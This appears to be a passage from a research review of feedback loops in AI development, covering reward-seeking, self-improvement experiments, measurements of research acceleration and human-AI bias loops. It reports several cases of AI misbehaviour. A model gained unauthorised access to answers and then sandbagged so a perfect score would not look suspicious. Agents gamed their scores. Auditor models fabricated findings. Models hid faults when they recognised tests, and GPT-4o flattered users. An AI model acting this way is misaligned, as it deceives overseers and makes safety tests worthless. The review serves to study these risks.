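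In the selection loop, a developer may find a fault and train against it, but the model may learn only that graders dislike the fault in that setting. It would then pass the next test of the same kind and keep the fault elsewhere. Højmark and colleagues cite early support for this concern from a 2025 study, in which safety training carried over less well to new situations when the model was more aware of its graders.

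### Why a trait spreads during training

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, presents Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for explaining such changes. It measures the separate training pressures that make a trait more common, so that developers can remove the pressure responsible for a bad trait instead of suppressing the trait afterwards. The team tested it on several reinforcement learning set-ups.

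The most basic pressure is easy to write down with the equation for evolutionary games. If a share *p* of a model's answers show some trait, then

d*p*/d*t* = *p*(1 − *p*)(*R*<sub>1</sub> − *R*<sub>0</sub>)

where *R*<sub>1</sub> is the average reward of answers with the trait and *R*<sub>0</sub> the average reward of answers without it. (This is a textbook simplification and not the framework itself.) The trait spreads if answers that have it score better, whether or not it is the reason they score better. Suppose a model mentions the grader mostly when it is working carefully, and careful work scores well. Mentions of the grader will then become more common even if they contribute nothing.

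*Physics of RL* uses a mathematical toy model to argue that more diverse reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to become a reward-seeker, one that tries to please the grader. A simpler calculation shows why this could happen. Suppose each kind of task has its own trick for fooling the grader, and the model starts out using that trick in 1% of its answers and thinking about the grader in 0.01%. Each round of training doubles the weight of successful answers relative to failed ones, and there is enough computing power for 20 rounds.

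| Kinds of task | Doublings for each trick | Doublings for thinking about the grader | Final share of answers that involve thinking about the grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 | 1% |
| 2 | 10 | 20 | 90% |
| 4 | 5 | 20 | 99% |

When training has only one kind of task, the trick specific to that task keeps its hundredfold head start over thinking about the grader. With four kinds, each trick is reinforced in only a quarter of the training, while thinking about the grader works on every task and is reinforced throughout. In the *Physics of RL* model too, enough task variety can make reward-seeking dominant even if it is very rare at first.

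But honestly trying to do the task well is also rewarded everywhere, so variety favours that too. How far the two strategies diverge depends on how often the grader is wrong. Suppose it wrongly fails honest work in one round out of 20. The ratio of grader-pleasing to honest effort then doubles every 20 rounds. This makes little difference at first, but after 200 rounds the ratio has grown about 1,000-fold. On this reasoning, developers who add variety should worry less about the variety than about the quality of the graders that come with it, and small grader errors matter more the longer training runs.

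Training can also amplify traits that the grader ignores. *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* gives the example of a model that can complete a coding task while happy or while distressed, for the same reward. Suppose it succeeds happily in 20% of attempts, succeeds in distress in 10% and fails in the rest. Common training methods reinforce a successful approach each time the model tries it, so the happy approach is reinforced twice as often and its lead grows. The doubling calculation above leaves out this effect. Habits that a model picked up from its training text could strengthen in this way during reinforcement learning, which would connect the training-data loop to the selection loop.

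A large developer could test the prediction about variety fairly easily. It could train two copies of the same base model, one on ten kinds of task and the other on a thousand, with the same computing power and equally accurate graders, and then measure both with Højmark's method.

### What a passed test is worth

A model that tries to please graders has a reason to behave well whenever it thinks it is being tested. Suppose a new model has a 10% chance of having a serious fault, which the developer's tests would expose 90% of the time if the model did not recognise them as tests. If it does recognise them, it hides the fault. The table shows how likely the fault is after the model passes.

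| Chance that the model recognises the tests | Chance of a fault after a pass |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1.1% |
| 50% | 5.8% |
| 95% | 9.6% |

In the last row, the developer learns almost nothing from a pass, because a faulty model would nearly always pass too. A failed test would still be informative.

Estimates of how often models think about graders depend on the setting and the method of measurement. In tests designed to bring out such thinking, Højmark and colleagues found that the o3 checkpoints reasoned openly about the grader in 30–32% of transcripts and took actions aimed at it in 39–42%. They also cite Anthropic's 2026 reports, which found that in about 5% of sampled training episodes, Claude Opus 4.8 showed internal signs of awareness of a grader that neither the prompt nor its written reasoning mentioned. A developer who read only the reasoning would have missed these cases. In another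 example from the reports, a Claude Mythos model got unauthorised access to the correct answers and then deliberately submitted a worse solution, reasoning that a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

These figures don't show whether awareness of a test changes a model's behaviour, since a model may notice a test and act as it would have anyway. There is some causal evidence for Claude Fable 5. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the model's internal representation of the grader during training, its behaviour changed and it earned less reward. Researchers would have to repeat the experiment in safety tests to find out whether the effect also occurs there.

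Developers also need to know how often a model suspects a test in ordinary use. If it suspects one 90% of the time both in tests and with customers, good behaviour prompted by that suspicion will mostly carry over. A large difference between the two rates is dangerous, so developers cannot judge how much to discount test results from a high rate in tests alone.

One response is to make tests more realistic, and developers increasingly have AI systems run them. But the tester is then subject to selection too. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to investigate other models for hidden faults. When they rewarded it for alarming findings, or for correctly identifying a fault they had planted, it learned to manufacture alarming findings or announce conclusions it had not established. It did better when a judge compared two investigations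 of the same model and half of the training cases had no planted fault. Its realism score rose from 4.6 to 14.0, slightly above the larger Claude Opus 4.6's 13.1, although they had not rewarded realism separately.

Another response is Højmark's method, which puts the belief into the weights instead of the prompt. When researchers openly state what the grader and the user each prefer, a model can recognize that it is being tested. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, for example, treated a conflict between the two as a test and wrote its code the way the user wanted.

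### Small loops of self-improvement

In the experiments so far, people decided what to train and how. Two studies from 2026 let AI systems make more of these decisions. They help to separate three claims that are often confused: that a system gets better at its tasks, that the gain carries over to tasks it has never practised, and that the improved system is better at making further improvements. The third claim matters most for the research loop.

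In *Recursive Self-Improvement through Multi-Agent Self-Supervision*, Lee, Xu and colleagues (2026) had copies of one model, Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B, work as a team on research tasks in finance, robotics and pharmacy. The same model judged the results and rewrote the instructions that divided up the work. Once it had found a good division of labour, the researchers fine-tuned it on transcripts of the best runs, with those instructions removed, so that it would learn to organise the work without them. They then repeated the process with the new model, completing two cycles in all, using eight practice tasks.

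In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) describe AIDE², a system that rewrites the program around a model without changing the model's weights. This program decides what to try next and what to keep in memory. Over eight days, AIDE² produced 99 rewrites of a research agent. Each version got the same budget for a set of AI research tasks, and AIDE² kept a rewrite only if its grade beat the best so far. It kept seven, and the grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778. The agent that engineers at Weco AI, the company behind AIDE², had developed over two years scored 0.749. Two more runs kept two and four rewrites.

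Picking the best of many noisy grades exaggerates the gain. If 99 agents were equally good and each grade had a random error of about 0.01 (one standard deviation), the agent with the highest grade would appear about 0.025 better than it was. So showing that the system improved at all requires tests on other tasks. Srikanth and colleagues tested the final agent on four outside benchmarks, including a weather-forecasting problem unlike anything in the selection tasks, and it matched or beat the human-built agent on all four. However, an agent from halfway through the run did better than the final one on two of them, so the gains did not grow steadily.

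Lee and colleagues' model also improved on three new tasks. After two cycles, outside judges preferred its results to those of the original model 69.9% of the time. On four public research benchmarks, its score per token of output was 1.2 to 1.6 times as high, though a model can raise that ratio by writing less, so it measures efficiency more than ability. Together, the two studies show fairly convincingly that a system can improve itself in a small closed loop and that the gains can carry over to new tasks.

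AIDE² also produced an unexpected drop in cheating. On a separate set of tasks, speeding up code that runs on AI chips, the share of runs in which the agent gamed its score fell from 55% to 32%, compared with 39% for the human-built agent. This is probably because AIDE² selected agents using scores hidden from them, so an agent gained nothing by gaming the scores it could see while working. The hidden scores kept the selection loop a balancing one, at least for this kind of cheating. But 32% is still high, and the hidden scores helped only because they measured what the researchers wanted.

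The evidence that improved systems are better improvers is much weaker. In the main AIDE² run, Weco's human-built agent wrote every rewrite, so a better research agent could not speed up the next one. The accepted rewrites came at steps 2, 6, 28, 39, 47, 63 and 85, with no sign of speeding up. When Srikanth and colleagues had one of the new agents write the rewrites, it also found improvements, but they could not tell whether it was better at this than the human-built agent. According to *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026), Wang and colleagues found that an agent's benchmark score does not always match its potential for further self-improvement, so they judged agents partly by their descendants.

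Lee and colleagues come closer. Their model practised only the research tasks, but it also got better at its other two jobs. Its accuracy as a judge rose from 73% to 93%, and it became faster at finding good ways to divide up the work. An improver needs both abilities, but it is unclear whether these gains made the second cycle more productive than the first. The win rate over the original model was 53.9% after one cycle and 69.9% after two, which looks like acceleration. But in another comparison in the same study, a model trained for one cycle had a win rate of 68.3%. If the figures are comparable, the second cycle may have added very little.

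*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Wu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, similarly concludes that in limited settings some systems have improved how they produce later updates, but nobody has established reliable acceleration.

Settling whether an improved agent produces larger gains would take many more runs, and Weco's main run took eight days. Suppose a typical run raises the grade by 0.05, runs vary by a standard deviation of 0.02, and an improved agent's gains are a fifth larger. Researchers would then need about 63 runs with each agent in charge to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

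## Trials, surveys and records from inside AI companies

AIDE² rewrote its agents on a fixed set of tasks and finished in eight days. At an AI company, the research loop involves hundreds of people, a limited stock of chips and training runs that last weeks or months, so the loop's strength is much harder to measure. Estimates of how fast people work with AI range from 0.84 to 12 times their speed without it. They differ partly because they come from different years, and partly because some are timings of a single coding task and others are judgments of a researcher's whole output or the progress of a company's models.

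### A trial that developers outgrew

In a randomised trial, chance decides who uses AI, so differences in skill or enthusiasm should not explain the result. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, ran such a trial from February to June 2025. Sixteen experienced developers listed 246 real tasks in open-source projects they knew well, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI for each one. The developers took 19% longer on the tasks where they could use AI. They had expected beforehand that AI would save 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved about 20%.

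The slowdown result is now out of date. In March 2025 the best models had a time horizon of about an hour on METR's tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put public models at up to 27 hours by November 2025, on new and harder tasks. The developers overestimated their own speed by a factor of about 1.5, which is still relevant because much of the later evidence consists of people estimating their own speed.

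METR began a second trial in August 2025, with more developers and newer tools, but it did not get a reliable answer. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explain in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that a growing number of developers declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which changed who took part. Some developers also ran several agents at once, which made it hard to define the time spent on each job. If three agents work on three jobs from nine until noon, each job takes three hours by the clock but perhaps one hour of the developer's attention.

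Refusals make AI look less useful than it is. Suppose AI cuts 40 of a developer's 100 jobs from four hours to one, and makes no difference to the other 60, which take two hours each. Over all 100 jobs, AI saves 43% of the time. If the developer keeps 30 of the 40 out of the trial because they might have to do them without AI, AI appears to save only 19%. The trial also underestimates the savings if the developers who gain most from AI don't take part. Based on conversations with participants, Becker and colleagues believe that AI helped developers more in early 2026 than it had a year earlier, but they cannot tell from their data how much more.

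A company could still run a trial that its staff would accept. It could randomly choose which teams get a new model first and which use the previous one for another month, so no team would have to work without AI. This would also come closer to measuring how much each new generation of models adds to the speed of research, which is what the research loop depends on.

### What staff report

By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from a few percent before February 2025. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, since lines of code measure quantity, not quality. In March 2026, it polled 130 of its research staff. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Claude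 Mythos Preview as without AI, on the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway. Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower.

Some of the extra work would never have happened without AI. In April 2026, for example, Claude made over 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to make them. But Anthropic would probably not have paid an engineer for four years of this work, so the fixes were worth less to it than four years of an engineer's time.

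In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on AI safety, objects that nobody outside Anthropic knows what "four times" means. On one strict reading, AI would be as useful to Anthropic as having every employee do everything, including meetings and thinking, four times as fast. Redwood calls this serial labour acceleration. Its rough guess for Mythos Preview was 1.55 times, or about 1.75 times for research engineering alone.

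Suppose a researcher spends 20 hours a week coding and 20 hours on everything else, and AI then makes her coding ten times as fast. She can now do her old week's work in 22 hours instead of 40, a gain of 1.8 times. But if she keeps coding for 20 hours a week, she produces ten times as much code, and her new week's work would have taken 220 hours by hand, a gain of 5.5 times. She could honestly report either number. The value of AI to her employer probably lies in between, because the extra code is likely to be less important than the code she would have written anyway.

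Anthropic's earlier surveys had similar problems. In a review of the company's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) found that a survey of model use provided little evidence about risk because of its small sample, framing and coarse answer options. Anthropic had also counted a missing response as a "no". METR agreed that the models of the time were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, but based this conclusion on other evidence, including its own tests.

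By October 2026 the self-reports were much higher. In informal Slack polls, staff voted with emoji on how much faster the best internal model made them, and the average was about 12 times, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). METR treated this as very loose evidence. If Anthropic's staff overestimate their speedup as much as the developers did in 2025, a reported speedup of 4 times is really about 2.7, and one of 12 times is about 8. But the error need not stay the same, since people who hand over whole days of work may find it even harder to imagine doing that work by hand.

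Anthropic has tried to measure research judgement more directly. It found 129 moments in real sessions when a researcher had taken a wrong turn, showed models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, compared each suggestion with the researcher's choice. It preferred Claude Opus 4.5's suggestion 51% of the time and Mythos Preview's 64% of the time. Anthropic warns that this does not mean the models have better judgement than its researchers, because it chose moments when the researchers had gone wrong. The 13-point rise is about two standard errors, so it is probably real unless the Claude judge simply prefers the style of newer models.

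### How often agents finish a job

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimates that in October 2026 the company's agents completed, without help, 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success rates varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

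These success rates are easier to interpret than opinions, but they don't show how much faster the work gets done. Suppose a task takes a researcher three hours, while giving it to an agent and checking the result takes her half an hour. If the agent fails, she still has to do the task herself.

| Agent's success rate | Researcher's average time | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 23% | 2.8 hours | 1.07 |
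| 46% | 2.1 hours | 1.4 |
| 79% | 1.1 hours | 2.7 |

With these numbers, an agent that succeeds less than about 17% of the time wastes more of her time than it saves. Above that rate, each further improvement raises her productivity by more than the last, so her productivity can accelerate even when the success rate rises steadily.

Researchers also choose which tasks to hand over. The agents improved by more than the difference between the two rates if researchers gave them harder tasks in October than in March, and by less if researchers had learned which tasks agents were good at and handed over more of those. OpenAI could separate improvement in the agents from changes in the choice of tasks by giving its newest agents the same tasks it gave the old ones in March.

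Cost may become a balancing influence. The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, or $600,000 over 250 working days. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) reads OpenAI's chart as showing that use at the 90th percentile reached about $7,500 a day in August, after doubling in roughly five weeks. dprkay thinks spending can double only a few more times before it becomes unaffordable, even if the real cost is a tenth of the list price. Cheaper models would raise that limit.

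### From faster staff to faster progress

Making researchers four times as fast does not make models improve four times as fast, because research also needs computing power for experiments, and some progress comes simply from larger training runs. Redwood Research converts one into the other with rough assumptions. If employees work *s* times as fast and the supply of chips is unchanged, then

speed of progress = ⅔ × *s*<sup>0.55</sup> + ⅓

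Here two thirds of progress comes from better algorithms and one third from growth in training compute, which AI is assumed not to affect. The exponent 0.55 is the weight of labour in algorithm research, and experiment compute has the remaining 0.45. Redwood Research also considers labour exponents of 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible. The table shows how much the choice of exponent matters.

| Speed of staff | Progress, exponent 0.3 | Progress, exponent 0.55 | Progress, exponent 0.7 |
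|---|---|---|---|
| 1.55 (Redwood Research's guess) | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 4 (March poll) | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2.1 |
| 12 (October polls) | 1.7 | 2.9 | 4.1 |
| 40 | 2.3 | 5.4 | 9.2 |

The last row relates to Anthropic's estimate, in its system card for Mythos Preview, that doubling overall progress would take roughly ten times the staff uplift it had observed. If the observed uplift was 4, the required uplift would be 40. With Redwood Research's central exponent, progress would double when staff became 5.3 times as fast, and with the lowest exponent, 21 times as fast. Anthropic may have meant something looser by "uplift", but in that case the poll could not be used to measure how close the company was to its own warning level.

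### METR's assessment of Anthropic

A more direct approach is to look at how fast the models are improving and then ask why. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. They saw scores for unreleased models but did not ask to try them. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR took no payment, though Anthropic provided free use of its models for the work. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

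METR's main public measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, scores have risen at 1.9 times their earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. In other words, Anthropic made about as much progress on benchmarks in a year as it had in the previous two, according to METR, as quoted in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026).

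The interval is narrower than the real uncertainty because it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumptions about how the difficulty of test tasks is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate was 1.4. METR offers two explanations for the lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. Only the first explanation would mean that 1.9 is too high.

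It also matters whether progress became steadily faster or jumped once. If one unusually good model put Anthropic six months ahead of its old trend, later models could keep that lead without improving any faster than before. Mowshowitz (2026) acknowledges in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that, based on the public models alone, one can argue this happened with Mythos Preview. The newer unreleased models continue to improve quickly, which makes a jump alone less plausible. But dprkay replotted the data and found that a jump followed by a slope about 1.6 to 1.7 times the old one also fits well. That would still be a lasting acceleration, but a smaller one than METR's central estimate.

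Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. They would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. They warned that the benchmarks were increasingly saturated and the gains may not carry over to messier work that is harder to grade.

METR guesses that AI causes perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. It is confident that faster growth in training compute is not the reason, but thinks that other factors played a large part in late 2025. Some researchers it interviewed named hiring as a major cause. Another possible cause is that Anthropic was late to benefit from large-scale training in reasoning. In a November 2026 post in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, nostalgebraist pointed out that OpenAI's models had a similar doubling of pace in 2024, when coding agents were too weak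 to explain it.

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) use METR's two numbers to estimate that AI speeds up progress by a factor of about 1.7. Progress is 1.9 times as fast as before and AI causes 80% of the increase, so the speed-up due to AI is 1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72. The same calculation with the 1.4 estimate for all developers gives 1.3.

Their result also tests the AI Futures Model, which they help to develop. Less than three months earlier, even under its most aggressive assumptions, the model had given a chance of under 4% that AI would speed up progress this much by November 2026. They now expect AI systems that can replace a company's best human researchers to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. The old forecast was probably too slow, but the new one depends heavily on METR's estimate, which is itself uncertain.

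### How fast the researchers would have to be

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much AI must have sped up researchers if it has roughly doubled the pace of AI progress. Algorithms are only one source of progress, so their improvement must have sped up by perhaps two to three times. If labour and experiment compute matter equally, labour must have sped up by the square of that factor, or four to nine times. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the labour speed-up has to keep growing to hold the new pace. Cotra therefore estimates a speed-up of about 10 times, with a lot of uncertainty.

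This is close to the 12 times that staff reported, but the agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Redwood Research's formula, which leaves out the loss of easy ideas, gives a labour speed-up of 2.4 if progress is 1.4 times as fast, 4.7 if 1.9 times and 11 if 2.8 times. So estimates that METR considers possible are compatible with a very wide range of claims about the labour speed-up. A better check would be to follow the same teams over time and count finished experiments that changed the next model.

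METR reports that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, though researchers described "signs of life". According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This is probably the most important finding for judging whether the research loop will strengthen, but outsiders cannot check it because Anthropic redacted the details.

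### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and important intermediate measurements. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could speed up other developers. That concern is reasonable, since publishing a useful research method could strengthen the competition loop. But as a result, readers can examine the benchmark trend and have to trust METR on most of the rest, including the 80% figure.

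METR has some incentive to go easy on AI companies, because they decide whether to give it access again, and it acknowledges that criticising redactions could affect its access. It still criticised Anthropic in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of July 2026 was low, but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

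Small differences in the estimates matter in the dispute over that threshold. In the public version of its August report, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster but had not yet doubled its speed, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). In the private version, according to Brinsa, Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 and considered it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version.

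Under the policy Cotra describes, Anthropic reaches its threshold when overall progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the reason for the speedup. Cotra reads METR's report as showing that Anthropic has crossed this threshold. But when an estimate has an interval of 1.5 to 2.8, the company cannot tell whether the true figure is above 2. A safer rule would apply once the upper part of the interval passes the threshold, so that poor measurement leads to earlier precautions.

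### OpenAI's pretraining record

The study of Anthropic covers one company and relies mostly on benchmarks, which companies may train towards. Pretraining loss, a different kind of measure, is a model's average error in predicting unseen text before any later training. It is the logarithm of perplexity. In November 2026, OpenAI published a record of this loss for its base models in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. METR's *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) calculates that the loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025.

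This is surprising because standard scaling laws predict a slowdown. Each tenfold increase in compute cuts the reducible loss, the part that better training can still remove, by the same percentage. If the reducible loss starts at 1 and steady compute growth cuts it by 10% a year, it falls by 0.100 in the first year, 0.090 in the second and 0.081 in the third. To speed up the fall, a company has to increase compute faster than before or find better data or algorithms.

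The sevenfold figure describes prediction error and METR's 1.9 for Anthropic describes a benchmark index, so the two are not comparable. The sevenfold figure also does not mean that AI made OpenAI's researchers seven times as productive, because a single good idea from a person or an unusually large new data centre could lower the loss sharply within months. OpenAI wrote that AI could conceivably bring an avalanche of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027, which suggests that it expects most of AI's contribution to come later.

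Using OpenAI's own code as the test text could also matter. If AI systems wrote much of that code, newer models might predict it well partly because they resemble the systems that wrote it. OpenAI could check this by measuring the loss separately on code from before 2023, as long as it had kept that code out of the training data. Even so, two companies' records turned upwards within months of each other on different measures, so a quirk of Anthropic's index is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

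### Has safety research sped up as much?

The best-known result for safety is from Anthropic's April 2026 trial on weak supervisors. Agents closed 97% of the performance gap between a weak model and a strong model trained on correct answers, while two human researchers closed 23%. If the weak model answered 60% of questions correctly and the strong model 80%, a strong model supervised by the weak one would get 79.4% with the agents' method and 64.6% with the researchers' method.

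This was a much better result, but it does not establish a speed-up. The agents worked for 800 hours in total, while two people working full-time for a week would put in about 80. The people closed more than twice as much of the gap per hour, although the last part of a gap is usually the hardest to close. The agents' advantage was that many could work in parallel, for about $22 an hour in computing costs. Nobody reported how far the two researchers would have got in ten weeks, the time they would need to match the agents' total hours.

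A more serious limitation is that the agents could test each idea against correct answers. The research is meant for a future in which AI systems know more than their supervisors and nobody has correct answers to test against. The methods also did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models, so closing 97% of the gap does not mean that 97% of the problem is solved. The experiment does show that agents can design and run safety experiments by themselves once people have chosen the problem and given them a clear score to raise.

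No published measure compares the speed-up of safety research with that of capabilities research. AECI covers only capabilities, and Anthropic has published only a single median for all 130 research staff in its March poll. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divides its computing power between capabilities and safety, but Anthropic dropped this part midway, before METR reached a conclusion. Even a completed check would have shown only how much computing power each kind of research received, not what the research achieved.

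Some comparisons would be cheap to make. Anthropic could ask its safety and capabilities teams the same questions and publish their answers separately. Both groups might exaggerate, but the ratio of their answers would still be informative if they exaggerated to about the same degree. Anthropic could also give every new model the weak-supervisor problem, as it already does with its training-code test. Each time, the agents would need new questions, and people would keep the final answers hidden until the agents had chosen a method. Computing would cost about $18,000 per model, based on the price of the first experiment.

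## Studies of people who use AI systems

Researchers can use company records to measure how fast models improve, but not how the models affect users. They have good experiments on how AI systems influence people. The evidence that people's reactions influence later systems comes from a well-documented incident at OpenAI and a set of simulations. The evidence that these two influences form a user loop is much weaker.

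### How a small bias grew

*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) describes an experiment in which a bias passed from people to an AI model and then to other people. Glickman and Sharot showed 50 participants sets of 12 faces for half a second and asked whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. Half the sets were more sad, but participants chose "more sad" 53.1% of the time. The researchers then trained a neural network on these 5,000 answers.

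Another 50 people judged 150 sets alone and then 300 sets alongside the network. For each of those 300, they gave their own answer, saw the network's answer and could then change theirs. The researchers counted only the initial answers, so a rise in bias would mean that people had learned it and were not just deferring to the network. For comparison, they ran the same chain with people in place of the network.

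| Share of "more sad" answers | Chain with a network | Chain of people only |
|---|---|---|
| First group | 53.1% | 53.1% |
| Network or people who learned from the first group | 65.3% | 54.8% |
| New participants, alone | 49.9% | 50.6% |
| New participants, alongside the network or a person | 56.3% | 51.5% |

The share averaged 56.3%, rising from 50.7% in the first block of trials with the network to 61.4% in the last. It did not rise significantly in the chain of people.

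The network had more influence partly because it was more biased and partly because participants trusted it more. They changed their answer in 33% of the cases where the network disagreed with them, compared with 11% of the cases where a person did. When the researchers told participants that the network was a person, the share of "more sad" answers reached only 55.3% in the last block.

The network exaggerated the bias because people's answers were inconsistent. If a coin lands heads 53% of the time, the best way to predict it is to say heads every time. Glickman and Sharot confirmed this with artificial answers. When the answers were accurate apart from a 3-point lean towards "more sad", the network learned a 3-point bias. When the answers were random with the same lean, it chose "more sad" every time. A model that always gives its most likely answer should therefore exaggerate people's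 leanings most on questions where their answers are least consistent. A chatbot that varies its answers in the proportions it learned would exaggerate less.

The bias was 3.1 points in the first group and 6.3 points in the last, which would be a loop gain of about 2. But the researchers did not train a second network on the last group's answers, so nobody knows whether another pass through the loop would double the bias again. They also did not test how long the bias lasts, and few people consult a chatbot about the same question 300 times in a row. People who worked alone mostly corrected themselves with practice. In the first group, the share fell from 56.7% in the first block to 51.9% in the later ones.

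The same influence can improve people's judgement. In another experiment, 120 people estimated what percentage of moving dots went to the right. An algorithm whose estimates were about 25 points too high raised people's own estimates by 2 points, and an accurate one reduced their average error from 15.0 to 13.5 points. The two algorithms influenced participants equally, although participants thought the accurate one had influenced them more.

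A third experiment used Stable Diffusion, a popular image generator. When asked for a photo of a financial manager, it produced a White man 85% of the time. Participants picked a White man as the person most likely to be a financial manager in 32% of trials before seeing these pictures and 38% afterwards. A control group that saw abstract patterns instead showed no significant change.

### Words that people pick up

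Outside the laboratory, changes in the words people use are easier to trace than changes in their beliefs. Early versions of ChatGPT used certain words unusually often, especially "delve". These words soon spread in scientific writing, but authors may have just pasted in ChatGPT's output. *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) therefore looks at speech. The revised version covers 824,634 podcast episodes of mostly unscripted conversation, up to April 2026.

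"Delve" might have become more popular without ChatGPT, so the researchers estimated how often people would have said it anyway. They used a synthetic control, which is a weighted average of the frequencies of words that ChatGPT neither favours nor avoids. They chose the weights so that this average closely followed the frequency of "delve" before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. For example, if the synthetic control predicts "delve" in 100 of every 10,000 episodes after the release and people say it in 144, the estimated effect is a 44% increase.

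Yakura and colleagues estimated how much ChatGPT's release increased the use of words it favours in podcasts. In science and technology podcasts, the 95% interval for the increase 13 to 18 months after the release was 22% to 63%. The increase was about 31% in business podcasts, while sports podcasts showed a slight fall. Of the 36 words that ChatGPT favoured most, 28 became more common, though the rise was statistically clear for only 13. When the researchers repeated the analysis as if ChatGPT had come out on various earlier dates, they found almost no effect. *The Impact of Large Language Models in Academia* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2024) also found that speakers at machine learning conferences had begun to use words typical of language models more often, though many conference talks follow a script.

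An experiment supports the causal claim. Yakura and colleagues had 496 people play a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" instead of "cup". After three minutes of unrelated tasks, the participants described new pictures aloud. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23%. Only 15 participants noticed anything odd about the chatbot's vocabulary.

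In the podcasts, the use of "delve" peaked around the middle of 2024 and then fell. By early 2026 it was 15% below the predicted level in science podcasts and 30% below in business ones. People had come to recognise the word as a sign of AI writing, and newer OpenAI models used it less than people did. Either change could explain the fall, and both would be balancing influences. But "boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" attracted less attention and stayed more common than before. People may be able to resist an influence once they notice it, but almost nobody in the experiment noticed it.

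According to *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI*, Cheng and colleagues found in 2026 that flattering answers from an AI system can make people less willing to take responsibility and repair a conflict. Such answers can also make people trust and prefer the system more. If developers train on those preferences, this harmful influence will grow.

### The GPT-4o update

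On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it four days later. The updated model flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened.

OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, which measure, for example, whether an answer is correct, safe and in line with the company's written principles. The update combined several changes that had each looked good alone, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

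A small change in the weight given to users' ratings can change which answer earns the higher reward. Suppose a flattering answer scores 1 point lower than a frank one on the main signal and 3 points higher on users' ratings. The frank answer's total reward is 0.2 points higher if users' ratings make up 20% of the total, but the flattering answer's is 0.2 points higher if they make up 30%.

OpenAI's checks before release did not stop the update. Results on the standard tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model liked it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for flattery and trusted the users' reactions. OpenAI therefore used users' approval both as part of the training reward and as evidence that the training had worked. A trial like this can catch only faults that users dislike.

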